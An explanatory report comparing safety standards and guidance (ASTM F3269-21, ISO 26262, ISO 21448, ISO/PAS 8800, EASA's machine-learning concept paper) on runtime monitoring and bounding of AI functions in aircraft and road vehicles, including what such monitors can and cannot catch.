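The standard closest to the Simplex architecture is ASTM F3269-21, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). ASTM wrote it mainly for drones and still lists it as active. Designers must define bounds that keep the aircraft safe, a threshold at which the monitor steps in, and a recovery function that keeps the aircraft within the bounds. They should also set an acceptable false alarm rate.

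Under this standard, the unverified function stays in control as long as its output remains within the threshold, and the safety system has failed only if the aircraft leaves the bounds. A drone that safely delivers a package to the wrong house would therefore comply. However, ASTM also requires consistency checks on the data the monitor uses, including comparisons between independently measured quantities. Such a check could have exposed the frozen sensors on the Lufthansa A321.

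The standard is meant to let developers upgrade the unverified function with few changes to the aircraft's certification, but each upgrade still needs a new audit for errors within the bounds.

Road vehicle standards go further. ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctions, and ISO 21448 adds hazards from what *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) calls a "correct but inadequate function". For example, a car may work as designed and still drive past a school bus. According to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), ISO 21448 has developers search for design weaknesses and the conditions that trigger them, then improve or restrict the function and monitor it in the field.

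ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), is a newer document that adapts both standards for AI. It covers "output insufficiencies" as well as hardware errors. ISO already plans to revise it. The August 2024 draft has a chapter on measures during operation, including collecting field data and revalidating and reapproving retrained models.

Hawkins shows how this can lead to requirements for correct outputs. The stop-sign detector must find signs in 95% of frames within 80 meters and place them within 1.2 meters of their true position. A sign placed three meters away is a valid output, but it violates the requirement. Engineers can test the detector on images with known answers. A car on the road has no true position to compare against, so passing those tests doesn't give it a way to catch the remaining errors.

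EASA's concept paper on machine learning in aviation (Issue 02, March 2024) sets several monitoring objectives. The system should check that its inputs are within the range and distribution it was designed for, its outputs are within performance limits, and its confidence is high enough. It should also record enough data for investigators to detect departures from expected behavior and reconstruct what happened. These objectives could catch some plausible but wrong outputs, particularly when the input is unusual. They would do little about a confident mistake on an ordinary input until someone analyzed the records.

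EASA is still developing this guidance. *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reports that the agency proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025, in response to the EU's AI Act, and planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply them to particular areas of aviation. In June 2026 EASA published a draft of Issue 03, which adds reinforcement learning and systems that operate with little or no human involvement. It accepted comments on the draft until August 12 (EASA, 2026).

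Grosvenor and colleagues, who developed a system with this design, argue that guidance for aviation, nuclear power and national security now requires an independent runtime check on every important action and a validated reference that makes the final decision. Their claim overstates what EASA's Issue 02 requires. Under Issue 02, applicants decide whether they need an extra layer of protection based on the remaining risk, and monitoring the output with a traditional backup is one way to provide it. If they add a layer, EASA says they may have to show that it is sufficiently independent of the model. That requirement could help with errors shared by the model and the monitor, if the monitor also reads the information that would reveal them.
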